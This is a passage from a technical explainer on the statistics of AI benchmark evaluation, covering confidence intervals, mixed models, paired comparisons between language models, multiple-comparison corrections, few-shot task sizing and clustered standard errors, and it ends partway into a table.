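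Generalized accuracy is then the average success probability over the whole bell curve of difficulties, not the success probability on a question of average difficulty. Suppose a language model has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. Its chance rises to 97% on questions 2 units easier but falls to 35% on questions 2 units harder. The average over all difficulties is about 70%.

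On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different interval widths. For generalized accuracy, plain averages with the usual formula gave valid but wide intervals, running each question several times narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula's intervals were much too wide. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as several neighbouring models did in the programming data.

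The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that the questions are drawn independently, and that each question is equally hard, on the log-odds scale, for every language model. The 100-question example breaks the first assumption, since the log-odds of its questions are all either 2.2 or −2.2. NIST describes the mixed-model estimates as accurate when the model is well specified, and notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. If the assumptions are badly wrong, the narrower interval may not have the stated coverage.

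A mixed model also separates variance between questions from variance across repeated runs of the same question. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about simple tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. This pattern is expected when the averages match, because the between-question variance $b$ and within-question variance $w$ must sum to $\mu(1-\mu)$, or 0.14 at 83%. Extra runs would therefore narrow the interval more on the logic task, and new questions would narrow it more on the table task.

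The estimated difficulties can reveal problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 language models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests that humans and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for humans.

### Clark's argument about test words

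Psychologists who study language had the same dispute half a century earlier. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and times many volunteers on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The traditional analysis treated the volunteers as a sample of people but the words as fixed. It could show only that people in general respond faster to these 20 nouns than to these 20 verbs, but researchers drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general.

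In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that the words should be treated the same way as the volunteers. *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*, a volume of a Dutch journal on language use, quotes him as saying that "almost everyone" doing the research made the mistake of treating them differently.

The mistake can be large. If nouns and verbs do not differ on average, but individual words differ in recognition time with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the gap between the averages of 20 nouns and 20 verbs has a standard deviation of $40\sqrt{2/20}$, or 12.6 milliseconds, from the choice of words alone. With enough volunteers to bring the standard error over people down to 5 milliseconds, the traditional test will report a significant difference about 47% of the time instead of 5%. More volunteers would make this worse, as more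 runs do for a pooled interval. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

Many researchers responded by running two tests, one on the per-person averages and one on the per-word averages, and requiring both to be significant. As Psychological Statistics' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains, an effect can pass both tests and still fail a correct one that combines the two kinds of variation. Suppose the difference is 20 milliseconds, with a standard error of 9 over people and 9 over words, so that it is 2.2 standard errors from zero in each test. Adding the two variances gives a standard error of 12.7, which puts the difference only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

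Clark's remedy, a statistic called min F′, in effect adds the two variances in this way. It counts some noise twice, because the random error in individual responses affects both the averages for people and the averages for words. Forster and Dickinson found that the test becomes very conservative when words differ little from one another. Clark also suggested showing every volunteer a different random sample of words. Differences between words then contribute to the differences between volunteers, so the traditional analysis gives the right answer. Someone evaluating a language model could likewise use new questions for every run, if enough were available.

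Critics replied that experimenters rarely choose words at random. Raaijmakers and colleagues, as summarised by Schuurman (2011), pointed out that researchers often match the words in the two conditions, for example by length and frequency, or use the same words in both conditions with different volunteers. The words then differ much less between conditions than two random samples would, and a test over people may be enough. Comparing two language models on identical questions also removes much of the difference in difficulty, but it doesn't remove any tendency for some questions to suit one of the models.

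Another reply is that treating the materials as fixed is sometimes right. Psychological Statistics gives the example of applied research on how people respond to one particular set of materials. A single item is also enough to refute a claim that something always happens, and products from the same factory may be so alike that their differences do not matter.

Mixed models later made it practical to treat people and materials as random at the same time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses the same family of methods to evaluate language models.

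### Which accuracy should an evaluator report?

Miller argues for generalized accuracy because an evaluation is meant to measure an underlying skill. People who use a model for school mathematics will not ask it the problems in a published test. A program that stored the answers to those problems would have a benchmark accuracy of 100%, with no run variance, and be useless for anything else, which shows why accuracy on the listed questions is seldom what people want to know. You could not detect such a program from an interval for generalized accuracy, however, because that interval would also have zero width around 100%.

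*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* agrees that most evaluations are meant to measure ability beyond the listed questions, but it gives exceptions. One is a driving theory test whose questions are all public, where the whole aim is to learn those questions. Another is an important unsolved problem. If a model solved one, nobody would object that the sample was a single question.

Ye makes a broader case for benchmark accuracy as the natural target when reporting on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection such as a bank of exam questions. Suppose a company will install a voice assistant only if it reliably carries out 200 commands listed in a contract. Those commands are the whole population of interest, so allowing for other commands the company might have listed would widen the interval for no reason. Benchmark accuracy also requires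 no assumption about how the questions were chosen, while an interval for generalized accuracy treats them as a random sample.

An interval designed for new problems can be much too wide for a fixed collection. Ye examined the share of problems a model solves at least $k$ times in 128 runs, using success probabilities fitted to real data. For the median $k$, the variance with the problems held fixed was about 6% of the variance with new problems, so the interval for new problems would be about four times too wide. But Ye accepts that some research questions concern a wider population of problems, such as whether reinforcement learning reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

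These arguments apply to different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. "Model A scored higher than model B on this benchmark" needs an interval for benchmark accuracy, while "model A is better at programming" needs at least one for generalized accuracy. Readers usually take a leaderboard as evidence for the second kind of claim, so generalized accuracy is the better default for leaderboards. An evaluator with two or more runs per question can publish $w$ and $b$ alongside the score, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, so that readers can compute either interval.

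### When the evaluation is complete

An interval for benchmark accuracy can shrink to nothing. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 80% of a 1,000-question benchmark right. If an evaluator tests it on 500 of the questions, drawn at random, the only uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy comes from the 500 that remain. When someone samples $n$ of $N$ questions without replacement, the variance is approximately

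$$\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

This gives a margin of 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 from the usual formula. With all 1,000 questions, the last factor and the margin are both zero, because the evaluator has measured the whole population. The margin for generalized accuracy is then 2.5 points.

This can happen even when the model is not deterministic. In some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can read the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. Miller recommends using this probability as the score where possible, because it equals $p_i$ and has no run variance. Its average over all the questions is exactly the benchmark accuracy.

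A score with zero sampling error can still contain other errors. An answer key can contain mistakes, and an automatic grader can accept wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues note that LeetCode's hidden tests are not exhaustive, and that its time limit can result in different verdicts for identical programs.

An evaluator can also have the exact score without being able to prove it. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each and random seeds fixed in advance. The target is the average of those 4,400 outcomes. If all five outcomes agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact average, but an evaluator who has seen only one outcome per task cannot tell whether the other four would agree. Cheng and colleagues proved that an interval with guaranteed 95% coverage must stay wide in some cases of this kind. For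 880 tasks, their lower bound on its full width works out to roughly one percentage point.

A small number of repeat runs can narrow the interval considerably. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of disagreements between the two runs to bound how far the unseen outcomes could move the average. They tested it on recorded results for 16 model configurations from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For 15 of the 16, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random from the full set, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

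Completing all 4,400 runs would remove the sampling error only for the model's accuracy on those runs. If the tasks had the same $w$ and $b$ as the 100-question example, the margin would still be 0.9 points for the model's expected accuracy on the 880 tasks and 2.8 points for its accuracy on new tasks of the same kind.

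## What does comparing two models on the same tasks fix?

A batch of hard tasks lowers most models' scores, so the averages of two models tested on the same tasks tend to rise and fall together. The gap between the averages then varies less than it would if each model had its own tasks. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and computes the interval from those differences.

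### The variance of a difference

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two models' scores on a randomly drawn task, and let $a$ and $b$ be their deviations from their own means. The difference $A - B$ deviates from its mean by $a - b$, and

$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$$

Averaging each term over all possible tasks gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

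The covariance, which is the average of $ab$, is positive when tasks that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. If each model is tested on separately drawn tasks, the covariance is zero and the variances add.

Suppose both scores have variance $v$ and their correlation is $r$ when the models share tasks. The variance of the difference is then $2v(1-r)$ with shared tasks and $2v$ with separate ones, so pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-r}$. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two few-shot methods on Traffic Signs, which gives a factor of $\sqrt{0.325}$, or about 0.57. An evaluator using separate tasks would need about three times as many tasks per model to get the same precision.

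When scores are 0 or 1, only the questions on which the models disagree affect the gap. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, only model A answers 30 correctly and only model B answers 14 correctly, for overall scores of 80.0% and 76.8%. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, so the 3.2-point gap is inconclusive. Calculating it from the 500 paired differences gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.8 points in favour of model A.

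Miller illustrates the reduction in variance with two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The paper gives the reduction as one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this is an arithmetic error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12, a reduction of one half. With this correction, the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time falls from Miller's estimate of 969 to about 727.

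### Why overlapping intervals are a poor check

Checking whether two models' separate 95% intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a significant difference. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds $2 \times 1.96 = 3.92$ standard errors. If the scores are also independent, their difference is significant at the 5% level once the gap exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2} = 2.77$ standard errors. This threshold is lower because the two scores seldom both land far from their true values in opposite directions.

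The next table applies three checks to logistic regression on the disjoint Traffic Signs tasks. CLIP features scored 77.02% ± 0.92 points and DINO features 75.58% ± 1.17, a gap of 1.44 points. The last row assumes that the correlation of 0.675 also holds for this pair.

| Check | Gap needed, in standard errors of one score | Gap needed on Traffic Signs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The separate intervals do not overlap | 3.92 | 2.09 |
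| The interval for the difference excludes zero, treating the scores as independent | 2.77 | 1.49 |
| The interval for the paired difference excludes zero | 1.58 | 0.87 |

Only the paired check would find CLIP ahead.

*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) relates the overlap between two confidence intervals to the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. When two independent 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, well below the usual 0.05 threshold. At a p-value of 0.05, the intervals overlap by a little more than a quarter of their width. Touching intervals correspond to a p-value of 0.05 only if they are 83.4% intervals. Cumming cites a review that found more than 60 articles in health science journals that treated touching 95% intervals as the threshold for significance.

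These rules do not apply to paired scores, because separate intervals contain no information about the covariance. Pfister and Janczyk (2013), in *Confidence intervals for two sample means*, show how much this can matter using invented ratings from five people under two conditions: 7, 3, 4, 2 and 5 in one, and 8, 5, 6, 5 and 7 in the other. The separate intervals, 4.2 ± 2.4 and 6.2 ± 1.6, overlap heavily. But every person's rating rose, by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 points, and the interval for the average rise is 2.0 ± 0.9.

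If confidence intervals computed separately for each model don't overlap, that is still good evidence that the quantities they estimate differ, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two standard errors. But overlapping intervals are not evidence that the two models are equally good.

### The verdicts in the few-shot experiments

Lafargue and colleagues compared six methods, each combining CLIP or DINO with one of three ways of adapting to a task. Six methods form 15 pairs, which gives 135 comparisons across nine datasets. With disjoint tasks, separate intervals were conclusive in 57 comparisons and paired tests in 94.

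Part of this gain came from abandoning the overlap rule rather than from pairing. Lafargue and colleagues publish both the accuracies and the paired test's verdicts for 45 of the comparisons, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The overlap rule is conclusive in 18 of them, a test that treats the scores as independent in 24, and the paired test in 37. About a third of the improvement therefore came from abandoning the overlap rule and required no task-level results.

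Pairing helped most when both methods used the same network. Fine-tuning a network for every task takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether it beats methods that need less compute on the same network. In 36 such comparisons, the overlap rule found one significant difference and the paired test found 18. Fine-tuning was worse in 14 of the 18, although its performance depends on settings such as the learning rate.

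With 600 reused tasks, separate closed intervals were conclusive in 114 of the 135 comparisons. According to the paper, 27 of these verdicts became inconclusive on disjoint tasks but conclusive again with pairing, and the paired test failed to confirm 12. These counts are inconsistent with the paired test's total of 94 conclusive comparisons. If 114 and 94 are both right, the paired test failed to confirm at least 20 verdicts, not 12. The counts may come from different runs or settings.

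An unconfirmed verdict may still be correct, because DTD yields only seven disjoint tasks, and even a paired test can miss a real difference with so few.

Some of the 94 significant differences found by the paired tests may be false positives. If no two methods differed, 135 tests at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives on average. Chance alone could not explain 94, but the tests do not show which, if any, are false. Many of the tests also share methods and tasks, so false positives will tend to occur together.

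### Comparing several models at once

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 2,000 repetitions, testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19.2% of the time. The rate would be 26% for six independent tests, but it is lower here because tests that share a model are correlated.

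The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced the rate to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Tukey's method uses the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of several averages whose true values are equal. Its guarantee is exact only when every model answers every question and the errors are independent with equal variance.

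An omnibus test checks whether the results are compatible with all the models being equally accurate. It gave a false positive in 5.2% of the simulations. A significant result implies that at least two models differ but does not show which ones, so Mandujano Reyes recommends following it with corrected pairwise tests.

The same paper tests six older open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.28, which implies a correlation of only about 0.37. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly with or without pairing, and three of the five survived the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Accounting for the shared questions made a clearer difference to the omnibus test, lowering its p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

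The significance of one of the three surviving differences depended on the method. A mixed model with random effects for subjects and questions gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes had first fitted a model with effects for subjects but not for questions. That model's standard error was 1.57 points, nearly as large as without pairing, because it didn't account for the difficulty of individual questions.

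In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. He used Holm's method to correct for all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking. Three adjacent pairs, with gaps of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significantly different. Chandrahas could not run a paired test because the results for individual questions were not public.

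Those three pairs would probably be significant in a paired test. The usual formula gives them uncorrected p-values of 0.017 to 0.029. If the models' scores had a correlation of just 0.1, pairing would lower the p-values enough for all three to pass Holm's test.

Evaluators can also build the correction into the intervals. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) computes intervals for the differences between all pairs of models and widens them so that, with the stated probability, every interval contains the true difference. If the interval for a pair includes zero, the paper treats the order of those two models as unresolved.

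### Reused tasks still give a closed interval

These corrections all adjust for the number of comparisons. They don't account for variance that was not sampled in the evaluation, and neither does pairing when few-shot tasks reuse the same images.

For a dataset $D$, let $m_A(D)$ and $m_B(D)$ be the two models' expected accuracies on tasks drawn from it. If $v_\Delta$ is the average variance of the task-by-task differences within a dataset, the average difference over $T$ reused tasks has variance

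$$\frac{v_\Delta}{T} + \operatorname{Var}\big(m_A(D) - m_B(D)\big)$$

Pairing makes $v_\Delta$ smaller than it would be with separately drawn tasks. The interval still leaves out the second term, because every difference comes from the same dataset. Photographs contribute to this term when they happen to suit one model, but not when they are unusually clear and help both equally.

The earlier textures illustration assumed a standard deviation of 6.5 points for task scores and 2 points for the dataset's average. Suppose that both models have these standard deviations, and that the correlation between the models is 0.675 for both task scores and dataset averages. With 600 paired tasks, the closed interval for the difference is plus or minus 0.42 points. The true standard error, including the choice of dataset, is 1.63 points, so the interval has 20% coverage for the average difference over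 new datasets of the same kind, the same as the closed interval for a single model.

Giving each model its own 600 tasks from the same dataset would produce a wider interval, plus or minus 0.74 points, with 34% coverage. Pairing lowers coverage here because it removes simulation error, which the interval includes, but not the dataset's effect on the difference, which the interval omits. Pairing narrows an open interval when the tasks are disjoint, whereas with reused tasks it is a substitute for running more tasks that takes less compute.

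### Which variance cancels in language-model comparisons

Language-model evaluations usually ask each question separately, so a paired interval can include the variance from the choice of questions. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the variances between questions of the models' success probabilities, $c$ the covariance of those probabilities, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ the average run variances. With $N$ questions and $R$ runs of each, the difference between the two scores has variance

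$$\frac{b_A + b_B - 2c}{N} + \frac{w_A + w_B}{NR}$$

Pairing reduces only the first term, the variance from sampling questions. On any given question, the two models' answers vary independently from run to run, so their run variances add in full. If we compare accuracy on the benchmark itself, the questions are fixed, so the first term disappears and pairing has no effect on the error.

In the 100-question example from the previous section, each model solves half the questions with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. Suppose two such models have the same success probability on 95% of the questions, which gives their success probabilities a correlation of 0.9. Run variance is then 36% of the total variance for a single score but 85% for the paired difference.

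| Runs per question | Standard error with separate questions, in points | Standard error with the same questions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 1.8 |

Repeated runs reduce the standard error only a little without pairing, and pairing reduces it more when there are many runs than when there is one. Using both, with five runs, reduces it from 7.1 points to 2.6.

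*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, measures these parts for real models. Its all-pairs method computes the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark and, where repeated answers are available, separates run variance from data variance. The paper covers more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks and settings. The run variance of a paired difference usually exceeds its data variance. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to runs.

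This finding is compatible with the LeetCode results, where the choice of problems contributed most of the variance in a single model's score. For the median model in those results, run variance was about a third of the variance between problems. For a pair of such models, run variance would contribute more than the choice of problems to the variance of the difference in scores if the correlation between their success probabilities exceeded about 0.66. Wang suggests that the same questions are hard for different language models because developers train the models on similar data with similar methods.

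The total variance of a paired difference was also predictable, and with one answer per question it was usually close to $p(1-p)/N$, where $p$ is the accuracy of either model. The standard error of the difference is therefore about the same as that of one score. Wang explains this with a model in which both language models have the same success probability on each question, and those probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$. In that model, half the variance of a single answer comes from the questions and half from the run. Subtracting the scores cancels the half from the questions and doubles the half from the run, so the total stays the same.

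On HumanEval, a Python programming test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference between two models with about 50% accuracy is 11 points if the evaluator neither pairs the scores nor averages repeated answers. Doing either reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing helps more when the models are closely related. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each issue's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

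Run variance is not always larger than data variance. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, run variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while total variance was similar at both settings. All the measurements come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and Wang does not adjust for groups of related questions.

With enough repeated answers, even a tiny difference between two models becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of one model that answers each true-or-false question correctly with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0.61. Repeated sampling could establish that difference, but both models would approach 100% accuracy if they answered each question many times and took the majority answer.

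### What evaluators have to publish

A paired comparison requires both models' scores on each item. In few-shot evaluation, the evaluator must also fix the random seed, so that later methods are tested on the same tasks, and save the accuracy on each task. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge these requirements as a drawback of paired tests, and they publish the seeds, task descriptions and accuracies for their own benchmark.

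For a comparison between two models whose standard errors are known, a published correlation is enough. Miller gives the formula

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

and recommends that technical reports include the correlation for each pair. But a table of correlations cannot include models that come out later, whereas item-level scores allow anyone to compare a new model with all the old ones.

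Item-level scores also show where a difference comes from. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the same average difference can result from small gains on most tasks, a few large reversals, or each system solving tasks that the other fails.

A leaderboard with one error bar per model cannot represent all the paired comparisons. Suppose that models A and A′ come from one developer and B and B′ from another. Within each developer's pair, a gap of 2 points is enough to be significant because the models succeed on nearly the same questions. Between developers, the gap must be 6 points. For readers to judge every pair by whether the bars overlap, the half-widths of the bars for A and A′ would have to add up to 2 points, as would those for B and B′, for a total of 4. But the half-widths for A and B would have to add up to 6, as would those for A′ and B′, for a total of 12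 from the same four bars, so no choice of bars works for every pair.

Some leaderboards avoid the problem by comparing every model with one reference model or by combining all of a model's comparisons into a single rating. Wang notes that both approaches lose information specific to each pair, and recommends that benchmark organizers publish the measurements for all pairs. Without those measurements, a reader can use the standard error of one model's score as a rough standard error for the difference, provided the two models have similar accuracy and give one answer per question.

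## How can an interval include the data without discarding tasks?

A confidence interval computed from few-shot tasks that share no images is valid for new images, but a small dataset yields only a few such tasks. An evaluator can make each task smaller to fit more of them, or keep overlapping tasks and correct the standard error. Question benchmarks need a similar correction when several questions refer to the same text.

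### How many queries should a disjoint task have?

Each extra query image makes its task's score more precise but leaves fewer images for other tasks. Lafargue and colleagues calculated the best tradeoff. Suppose a dataset has $C$ classes with $N$ images each, and a task uses $K$ classes with $S$ support images and $Q$ query images per class. The dataset then provides about $T = CN/(K(Q+S))$ tasks before its images run out.

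A task's score varies for two reasons. First, some tasks have harder classes or less typical support images than others. Let $a$ be the variance, between tasks, of the accuracy the model would have with unlimited queries. Second, the query images are a random sample. If the model has probability $p$ of classifying a random query from a given class correctly, one answer has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $h$ be the average of this over classes and tasks. A task averages $KQ$ answers, so its score has variance $a + h/(KQ)$. Dividing by $T$ gives

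$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{K(Q+S)}{NC}\left(a + \frac{h}{KQ}\right) = \frac{K}{NC}\left(aQ + \frac{b}{Q} + c\right)$$

where $b = Sh/K$ and $c = aS + h/K$. The first term in the last bracket grows with $Q$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, $a - b/Q^2$, to zero gives the minimum:

$$Q^* = \sqrt{\frac{b}{a}} = \sqrt{\frac{Sh}{Ka}}$$

The size of the dataset affects the width of the interval but not the best number of queries, $Q^*$. Using more support images per task raises $Q^*$, because each additional task then needs more images for its support set. It also tends to reduce $a$, since the choice of any particular support image matters less.

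Lafargue and colleagues checked the formula on simulated data with two classes, each drawn from a one-dimensional normal distribution. With five shots and 1,000 data points, the measured variance followed the predicted curve closely. With 20 or more shots, one large task gave the narrowest interval. On the real image datasets, the best number of queries was about 1 for one shot, 5 for five shots and 7 for ten, compared with the customary 15. This held for both CLIP and DINOv2 features.

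The formula also shows how much the customary number costs, if we take these optima as exact.

| Shots | Best number of queries | Disjoint tasks, compared with 15 queries | Interval width with 15 queries, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 times as many | 2.07 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2 times as many | 1.15 times |
| 10 | 7 | 1.5 times as many | 1.07 times |

Very small datasets gain a little more than this. With 15 queries per class, DTD has enough data for eight disjoint tasks, although the random sampler stopped after seven. With five queries per class, it has enough for 16, which also lowers the t-distribution multiplier from 2.36 (for eight tasks) to 2.13.

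In the comparisons between methods, using the best number of queries raised the count of conclusive paired tests only from 94 to 97. The table implies a small gain for five shots, but there is another likely reason. Five queries is the optimum for measuring one model's accuracy, and Lafargue and colleagues assumed that it would also suit the difference between two models. Pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks, so $a$ is smaller for a difference. If the two models' task accuracies have a correlation of 0.675 and their errors on individual queries are unrelated, the best number rises from 5 to about 9. In that case, intervals from 5 and 15 queries have almost exactly the same width.

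### Overlapping tasks and U-statistics

Tasks that share images can still give a good estimate, as a simpler problem shows. Half the squared difference between two numbers drawn at random from a population is an unbiased estimate of the population's variance. Ten numbers form 45 pairs, but at most five of them can be disjoint. If the population is normal with variance 1, averaging over five disjoint pairs gives a standard error of 0.63. Averaging over all 45 pairs gives the usual sample variance and reduces the standard error to 0.47. The overlap is a problem only if someone treats the 45 values as independent, which would understate the standard error as about 0.2.

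A U-statistic is the average of a quantity over every subset of a given size. Wassily Hoeffding developed the theory in 1948. In few-shot evaluation, each subset is the images in one task, and the quantity is the model's score on that task. The model's average accuracy over all possible tasks, $m(D)$, is therefore a U-statistic of the dataset, generalized to account for classes and for the two roles an image can play.

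Hoeffding's decomposition splits a U-statistic into contributions from single observations, then pairs, and so on. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which image $i$ raises the expected score of the tasks that contain it, compared with a random image of the same class. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of all possible tasks that contain it. Then

$$m(D) \approx \mu + \sum_i \pi_i \delta_i$$

and, because the images are independent draws,

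$$d = \operatorname{Var}(m(D)) \approx \sum_i \pi_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(\delta_i)$$

The approximation leaves out interactions between images. On DTD, each task uses 100 of the 840 images, so $\pi_i$ is 0.119. If $m(D)$ has a standard deviation of 2 points, as the earlier illustration assumed, a typical image shifts the score of its tasks by about 0.6 points.

An evaluator who runs 600 random tasks instead of all of them is computing an incomplete U-statistic. Its variance is $v/T + d$, so the evaluator only needs an estimate of $d$.

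Even a published closed interval gives an upper limit on $d$ when the classes are the same size. Averaging over all possible tasks is the same as averaging over all the ways of forming a set of disjoint tasks, so it is at least as precise as using one such set. If the dataset can supply $T_0$ disjoint tasks, then $d \le (v+d)/T_0$, which rearranges to

$$d \le \frac{v}{T_0 - 1}$$

On DTD, $v$ is 42.2 and the dataset is large enough for eight disjoint tasks, so $d$ is at most 6.0. Widening the published margin from 0.52 to 4.8 points gives a cautious interval for new images of the same textures, without further experiments.

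### Estimating the data variance from saved tasks

The jackknife, a standard way to estimate the variance of a U-statistic, leaves out one observation at a time, recomputes the average, and adds up the squared changes. Doing this directly would require 840 new evaluations on DTD, but the decomposition may allow a shortcut that reuses the tasks already run.

1. Run the standard evaluation, and save each task's score and its list of images.
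2. For each image, take the average score of the tasks that contain it. Subtract the average score of the tasks that contain its class but not the image itself. The result estimates $\delta_i$.
3. Square this estimate and subtract its sampling variance, $s^2(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of tasks in the two averages.
4. Multiply each result by $\pi_i^2$ and add them up to estimate $d$.
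5. Use $\sqrt{s^2/T + d}$ as the standard error.

Without the subtraction in step 3, the estimate of $d$ on DTD would be about 12 instead of 4. With 600 tasks, each image appears in about 71, so the estimates of $\delta_i$ have a sampling variance of about 0.71, more than twice the true variance of 0.34. Running 6,000 tasks would reduce this sampling variance to a tenth, so additional tasks make this interval more reliable, whereas they only make a closed interval narrower.

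### Redrawing the images

The bootstrap can estimate the same variance, provided the evaluator redraws images rather than task scores.

1. For each class, draw as many images as it contains, at random with replacement.
2. Build new tasks from the redrawn classes, run the model on them, and average the scores.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a few hundred times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

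Redrawing within classes keeps the classes fixed, so the interval applies to new images of the same classes. If several images show the same object, as in Traffic Signs, the evaluator should redraw them as a group. To compare two models, the evaluator should run both on the same rebuilt tasks and bootstrap the difference in their averages.

Step 1 can inflate the model's score because the redrawn classes contain copies of images. If a copy of a query image ends up in the support set, the model has effectively seen the answer. With 120 images per class and five support images, this happens to about 4.1% of queries. If the model normally has 80% accuracy but always recognises a copy, its average score will rise by 0.8 points, which is more than the closed interval's margin.

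The evaluator can keep an image from landing in both sets by letting each original image appear at most once in a task. An image with two copies in the redrawn class is still more likely to be picked than an image with one. A redrawn DTD class has about 76 different images, which is enough for a task that needs 20. In Omniglot, where a class has only 20 images, a redrawn class has about 13 different ones, so the tasks would have to be smaller.

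The averages also vary because each round uses a random set of tasks. If every round has as many tasks as the original evaluation, their variance estimates $v/T + d$, the variance the interval needs. To save computing time, the evaluator could run 100 tasks per round, subtract $v/100$ from the variance of the averages, and add $v/600$ for the 600 tasks in the original evaluation. Two hundred rounds would then take 20,000 tasks, which is quick for a simple classifier on stored features but slow for a method that fine-tunes a network on every task.

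Lafargue and colleagues expect that replacing the usual formula with the bootstrap would lead to similar conclusions, but they did not run it. Their experiments therefore don't show whether an image-level bootstrap has the right coverage on few-shot benchmarks. One good test would be to draw hundreds of small datasets from Quickdraw's 7.7 million test drawings, compute a bootstrap interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the average for the full collection.

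### Questions that come in groups

When several questions concern the same passage, as in DROP, the passages are the independent draws. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends groups the questions by passage:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $g$ runs over the groups. Within each group, the analyst adds up the deviations from the overall mean and then squares the sum. If all the questions about a passage are hard, their deviations are all negative and the squared sum is large. If the scores within groups are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the usual standard error.

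Suppose a test has eight passages with five questions each, and a model answers 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 of them correctly. Its score is 50%. The passage totals differ from their mean of 2.5 by 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −2.5. The squares of these differences add up to 30, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{30}/40$, or 13.7 points. The usual formula gives 7.9 points.

Miller's measurements on Anthropic models show how much the effect varies between benchmarks. When all groups have the same size $k$, the squared ratio of the two standard errors is about $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in the same group. The last two columns use this formula, so they are approximate for DROP and RACE-H, another reading-comprehension test, because their passages have different numbers of questions.

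| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by usual error | Implied correlation | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
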